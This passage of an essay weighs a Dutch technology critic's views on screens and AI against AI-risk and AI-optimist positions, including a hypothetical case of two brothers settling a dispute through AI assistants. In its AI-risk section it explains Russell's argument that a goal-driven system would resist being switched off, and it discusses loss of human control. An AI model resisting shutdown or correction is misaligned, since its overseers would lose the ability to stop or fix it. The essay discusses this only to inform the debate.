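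For *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American students how much money they would want for leaving TikTok for four weeks. The average was 59 dollars if other students stayed on it. But the same students would have paid an average of 28 dollars to have everybody leave, themselves included. Many of them seem to have used TikTok because the others did. Heavy use therefore proves neither that TikTok does people good nor Schnitzler's claim that the technology industry has given people the world they wished for.

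### Promises and proofs

None of Schnitzler's openly available columns is about AI hype (claims about AI that go beyond the evidence). The closest is his column on empathy, in which he warns that tracking and profiling influence how people feel, behave and think, and welcomes the European Commission's principle that technology should serve people and not the other way around. His view of promises about AI has to be inferred from this column and his books.

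Critics of AI hype often treat two complaints as one. The first is that AI can't do what the companies promise, and the second is that what it does, however impressive, is not what matters. Evidence about what AI can do is directly relevant to the first complaint but barely relevant to the second.

The complaint about AI's ability has held up poorly as a general verdict. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s, as Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. Their formulas are identical except that some terms in the determinant carry a minus sign. There is a fast way to calculate the determinant, but the proofs establish that there is none for the permanent,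 because the number of additions and multiplications required must eventually outgrow every fixed power of the table's size. Both proofs come in a version for Lean, a program that checks every step, so people can verify them without relying on the companies' word. The 2023 columnist whom Wiggers cites, who told readers that ChatGPT was actually very stupid, was describing software that has since improved beyond that stage.

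The companies have promised more than theorems. Schnitzler mocks the Silicon Valley story that technology makes the world "safer and more beautiful", and a mathematical proof is not evidence for or against that claim.

In September 2026, Terence Tao and other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, gave a reason why such results might disappoint. They declared in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding.

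A proxy is something people measure because it usually goes together with what they want. Solving a famous problem was a good sign that a mathematician had understood something, because it normally took a new idea, which the mathematician could then explain to colleagues. A machine's proof can be correct without helping its readers understand why the theorem is true. Step counts are also a proxy, and they stop being a decent sign of an active life when people pace around the house just to raise the number.

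Further proofs can't refute this argument, because it concerns what a proof is for. But a machine's proof can still lead to understanding. Mathematicians can take it apart, look for the key step and try to simplify the proof, much as they would with a colleague's, and people who can simplify a proof have understood much of it.

How much understanding matters also depends on the activity. A patient cares about the doctor's insight mainly because it makes the right diagnosis more likely. Understanding matters more in a student's essay, because hardly anyone needs the essay itself.

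Schnitzler's criticism of AI is mainly about values rather than technical limits. In *Wij nihilisten* he concedes that, given the inventiveness of the technology elite, what seems unattainable today may be within reach tomorrow. He mentions ChatGPT in the 2023 foreword without claiming that there is anything it can't do. A better chatbot also wouldn't answer the central question of his 2024 book, which is about a life worthy of a human being. By contrast, the philosopher Yuk Hui uses Kant to examine what AI can know and judge, and disputes that larger datasets will automatically produce more knowing machines, according to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Philosopher of technology Yuk Hui* (2026). New results could therefore prove Hui wrong in a way that they couldn't prove Schnitzler wrong.

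Schnitzler does come close to the complaint about ability when he attacks the belief that technology can solve everything. Besides the appathon, he mentions the "ecomodernists", who want to tackle the climate crisis with more nuclear power and more intensive farming. But calling supporters of nuclear power last men doesn't show whether it would help, which depends on reactors, costs and emissions.

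## His remedies, compared with AI-risk and AI-optimist views

Schnitzler has given much more advice about screen use than about AI, and most of his advice predates ChatGPT. Some of it is for phone users, and some is for politicians who could restrain technology companies.

### From screen-free rooms to warning labels

In his column on empathy, Schnitzler (2022) attributes the empathy gap partly to the absence of faces, posture and tone of voice in text messages. Online contact is also light and fleeting, so people who are used to it find messy in-person conversations harder to bear. He thinks empathy develops only when people face another human being as an "animated, sometimes somewhat erratic 3D reality".

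Schnitzler's remedy is "digital hygiene", which means using privacy-friendly search engines and platforms, and keeping certain times and places free of screens at home, at work and in education. A dinner without phones follows directly from his diagnosis, because it brings people face to face again. A privacy-friendly search engine doesn't do that, but it can help against filter bubbles, since companies then have less data for choosing what a person sees.

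Schnitzler's diagnosis of an empathy gap is doubtful. He writes that more and more studies find such a gap, and his main authority, Turkle, relied partly on a decline in American students' scores on empathy questionnaires. Sara Konrath, who led the research on that decline, later extended the series with colleagues in *Empathy Trends in American Youth Between 1979 and 2018* (2023) and found that scores had been rising again since about 2008, while smartphones were spreading. Questionnaires measure how empathic people think they are, so students may still have become worse at reading faces. But an "almost unbridgeable" gap should have had some effect on those scores.

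Schnitzler calls the European Commission's 2022 text on digital principles a "constitution for the digital age". That overstates its legal force, since it was a declaration and created no new rights that people could enforce in court. He then returns to what individuals must do.

He had asked more of politicians five years earlier. When asked in Erasmus Magazine's *If you’re reading this, you’re addicted* (2017) whether putting the phone away for a week was the answer, he replied, "No, absolutely not." He said governments should warn people, especially the young, about addictive products, and treat the attention industry as critically as they treat tobacco and gambling. He proposed a label stating how far a product shares its users' data with third parties, and hoped it would push platforms towards designs that collect less. He saw the revenue model as the root of the problem, and said changing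 it would take politicians who dared to challenge the power of technology companies.

These proposals suit social media better than chatbots. A student wouldn't find out from a label about data sharing that she learns less when a chatbot writes her essay. A general health warning like those on cigarettes wouldn't work well either, because smoking harms everyone who does it, while the same chatbot can harm one pupil and teach another. Schnitzler kept recommending the week offline after ChatGPT appeared, for instance in a 2024 lecture announced in the University of Twente's *Week of inspiration / Digital detox*. A week offline keeps people away from chatbots but doesn't teach them to use one well.

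None of his openly available texts discusses a law on AI, a pause in its development or the risk of human extinction, so his position on these is unknown. Before ChatGPT existed, VU Magazine asked him for the worst thing that could happen if technology stayed on its current path. He named the benefits scandal, and a future in which people obey their apps and "all start to look alike". His answer doesn't imply that he would dismiss a larger catastrophe.

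### Three accounts of the harm

In the foreword to Tilburg University's essay collection, van den Bosch describes two camps. One welcomes AI as a clever assistant that takes over dull work. The other fears the loss of humanity, judgement and independent thought, and a growing dependence on systems that people can't properly control. Schnitzler has more in common with the second camp. People who fear an AI catastrophe share that camp's worry about control, but they fear a different disaster, so they belong in a third category.

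| | Schnitzler | AI-risk view | AI-optimist view |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the harm? | People lose abilities and become more alike | AI escapes human control, possibly killing everyone | Mostly missed benefits, along with errors and neglected skills |
| When does it come? | It is already happening | When AI becomes capable enough, perhaps soon | Now, wherever people reject useful AI |
| Who must act? | Users, schools and politicians | Governments and AI companies | Mainly users, by learning to work with AI |
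| What would be success? | People living by values of their own | Powerful AI that remains safe and under control | Better work, science and care |

In *NRC* in 2025, Bogerd and Juijn wanted the government to prepare for superintelligent AI, AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. The computer scientist Stuart Russell explains the danger with a robot that has to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. A system with almost any other goal would have the same reason. This would be a nuisance in a coffee robot, but people might be unable to correct a system that plans much better than they do.

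In 2023, two Eindhoven researchers, Wim Nuijten and Daniel Kapitan, took the danger seriously enough to support a pause in large AI experiments, according to Cursor's *AI has the potential to save humanity*. The open letter calling for the pause asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also asked whether people should automate away all jobs, "including the fulfilling ones", which is close to Schnitzler's question about a life worthy of a human being.

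If Schnitzler is right, the damage is gradual and researchers can measure it as it happens, for example by testing pupils. On the AI-risk view, proof could come too late. Lode Lauwaert's *Wat niemand ons vertelt (ook ChatGPT niet)* (2025) opens with Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt, which said that uranium might soon become an important source of energy and that the government might have to act quickly. Einstein wrote it years before anyone had built a bomb. The precedent supports early attention, but Einstein could point to specific recent experiments in physics, and the route from today's AI to a loss of control is harder to specify.

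Bennie Mols takes the optimist view. In *Toen de papegaai begon te denken* ("When the Parrot Began to Think"), written in October 2025 for the third anniversary of ChatGPT, he predicts that the benefits of generative AI will far exceed its drawbacks, as they did with the computer and the internet. He accepts that AI makes mistakes but argues that correcting an imperfect answer is often faster than searching for a perfect one. He also tells readers to maintain their own crucial skills, so he and Schnitzler might give a student much the same advice.

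Schnitzler and Mols disagree about the internet as a precedent for AI. Schnitzler has spent a decade arguing that the internet did people more harm than they noticed, so he doesn't accept its supposed success as evidence that AI will turn out well. Mols's own reporting lends this view some support. In an article for ACM News in May 2025, Mols recalled that people had once hailed social media as a boost to democracy, and quoted the Michigan researcher Sarita Schoenebeck, who said that the harms now "feel very urgent and growing".

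### Critics of the companies who disagree about catastrophe

People who are hostile to Silicon Valley can still disagree about runaway AI. Marleen Stikker directs Waag and founded De Digitale Stad, an early Dutch internet community. In HUMAN's *Het is tijd om van onze techno-angst af te komen* (2023), she answers "Onzin" (nonsense) when asked whether AI might soon take on a life of its own.

She may well be right if a life of its own means that a machine develops desires, but Russell's argument doesn't depend on that. A chess program blocks its opponent's attack without wanting anything, because the blocking moves lead to a win. Proponents of the AI-risk view have to show that a system could do something similar in the real world, whether or not it has an inner life.

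The philosopher Gerben Bakker, in *Het monster van AI blijkt vooral de weerspiegeling van menselijk gebrek*, thinks that doom-mongering is dangerously fashionable and that more than enough is at stake without an apocalypse. AlgorithmWatch takes a middle position in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It takes long-term risks seriously but rejects a sole focus on artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people in all areas. It also objects that the schools of thought most concerned with the distant future receive outsized resources because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions. Schnitzler's criticism of the same companies is compatible with all of these positions, so we can't tell from it which he would choose.

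### What they could hold against him

Someone who fears a catastrophe will find digital hygiene irrelevant, because AI companies would still train their next models on schedule even if every household in Amsterdam put its phones away at dinner. Individuals can't fully opt out of AI either. In *Ook als je geen AI gebruikt, moet je er toch over nadenken*, Mario Veen compares AI to PFAS, the long-lasting chemicals that people take in with their drinking water. He writes that anyone who lives in society uses AI, and gives the examples of politicians' speeches and newspaper articles that people now write with it.

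Schnitzler answered part of this in 2017, when he told Erasmus Magazine that a detox was not enough and that politicians had to intervene. But he wanted them to act against business models built on data and attention. A company could drop advertising, collect no personal data and still build a system that nobody can control. Preventing that would require other measures, such as compulsory safety tests before release or a limit on how powerful new systems may be, and his open texts propose neither.

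His account of why people outsource could still be useful to those who fear losing control of AI, because an off switch only helps if somebody is willing to press it. Once a hospital can't plan its operations without an AI system, its directors will tolerate many warning signs before they turn it off. Applying his idea to off switches is an inference, but it suggests that people's desire for convenience could make a dangerous system harder to stop.

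Optimists can object that a critique of screens overlooks the people AI helps. In a January 2026 interview with Mols for *NRC*, the digital anthropologist Payal Arora described a shopkeeper in Kigali who writes product information with generative AI and a student in Bengaluru who translates homework with it. The people in her fieldwork see AI as an addition where human support is scarce. Schnitzler usually compares a screen with a conversation, a concert or a lecture hall, but without AI the student in Bengaluru may be unable to read her homework.

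Schnitzler told Erasmus Magazine, in answer to people who call him a Luddite, that technology of course "represents progress and hope", that the accusation was wearing thin, and that people should stop labelling critics as techno-pessimists. Arora's examples raise a different problem, which Schnitzler doesn't address in his open texts. Poor people appear in his work mostly as victims of profiling, and hardly ever as people who adopt a new tool because it solves a problem for them. His claims about students in Amsterdam, who have teachers and friends nearby, may still hold, but he can't generalise from those students to everyone who uses a chatbot.

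### An AI that does exactly what people ask

Suppose everyone relies on an assistant that does what its users mean, rather than granting their requests literally, as King Midas's wish was granted. Suppose it also refuses to help them hurt others and stops when they tell it to.

Two brothers have fallen out over their late mother's house. The elder asks his AI assistant to write a conciliatory letter, and the younger has his own assistant write the reply. After a few tactful exchanges, they agree on a fair price and end the quarrel.

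Many who hold the AI-risk view would call this a success, since the system did what both men wanted and either could have switched it off. An optimist would add that it took an afternoon instead of a year. Schnitzler's column on empathy, if extended to this case, would still imply a loss, because neither brother had to sit across from the other and find out what the house meant to him. They made peace without getting better at settling quarrels, and they will probably need their assistants again for the next one.

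Some people who study AI risk also worry about such dependence. The Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, has listed "enfeeblement" among the dangers of AI. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy and the state without any AI seizing power. States and companies look after people partly because they need people's work and taxes, and might stop doing so when machines provide both. The loss Schnitzler describes is different, because it would remain even if every institution went on treating the brothers well. The Dutch philosopher Jos de Mul has a concern closer to Schnitzler's. According to REINS's *Dutch National TV* (2014), he said on television that year that people can worry about growing dependence on AI without believing in a doomsday scenario.

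Whether the brothers lost something depends on what they would have done otherwise, since the letters are worse than an honest conversation but much better than ten years of silence. The elder brother could also have asked for something else. Rik van Noord, who researches AI in Groningen, helps students use language models as tutors and says that they get "a kind of personal attention" he couldn't have given them. Lieke van den Krommenacker (2026) reports this in *A chatbot as a tutor*, along with the warning that people who rely on AI too much lose skills. An equally obedient assistant could have rehearsed the conversation with the elder brother and then sent him to have it. Schnitzler's pessimism about the case therefore rests on his view that people mostly ask for ease.

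The case also helps explain why he recommends habits and education while others want bans. A government can stop a system that endangers people who never chose to use it, but forbidding two grown men to let a machine write their letters would be much harder to justify. Tobacco policy, which he uses as a comparison, is a middle course in which adults may smoke but the state warns them and protects children. A similar approach to AI would support rules on pupils' use of it at school more than restrictions on adults.

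Esther Keymolen, a philosopher of technology, offers a standard that could make his objection more precise. According to Computable's *AI vraagt om ander mensbeeld en exit-strategie* (2024), she follows the German philosopher Helmuth Plessner in seeing people as creative beings who never finish shaping their lives and often use technology to do it. She thinks regulation should protect this ability to change. By her standard, the problem is that the assistant gave each brother what he already wanted, when a difficult conversation might have changed what that was. She would have no objection to their using a machine. This standard would be hard to write into law, but a teacher could act on it by having pupils talk through a quarrel themselves before they ask a chatbot for help.
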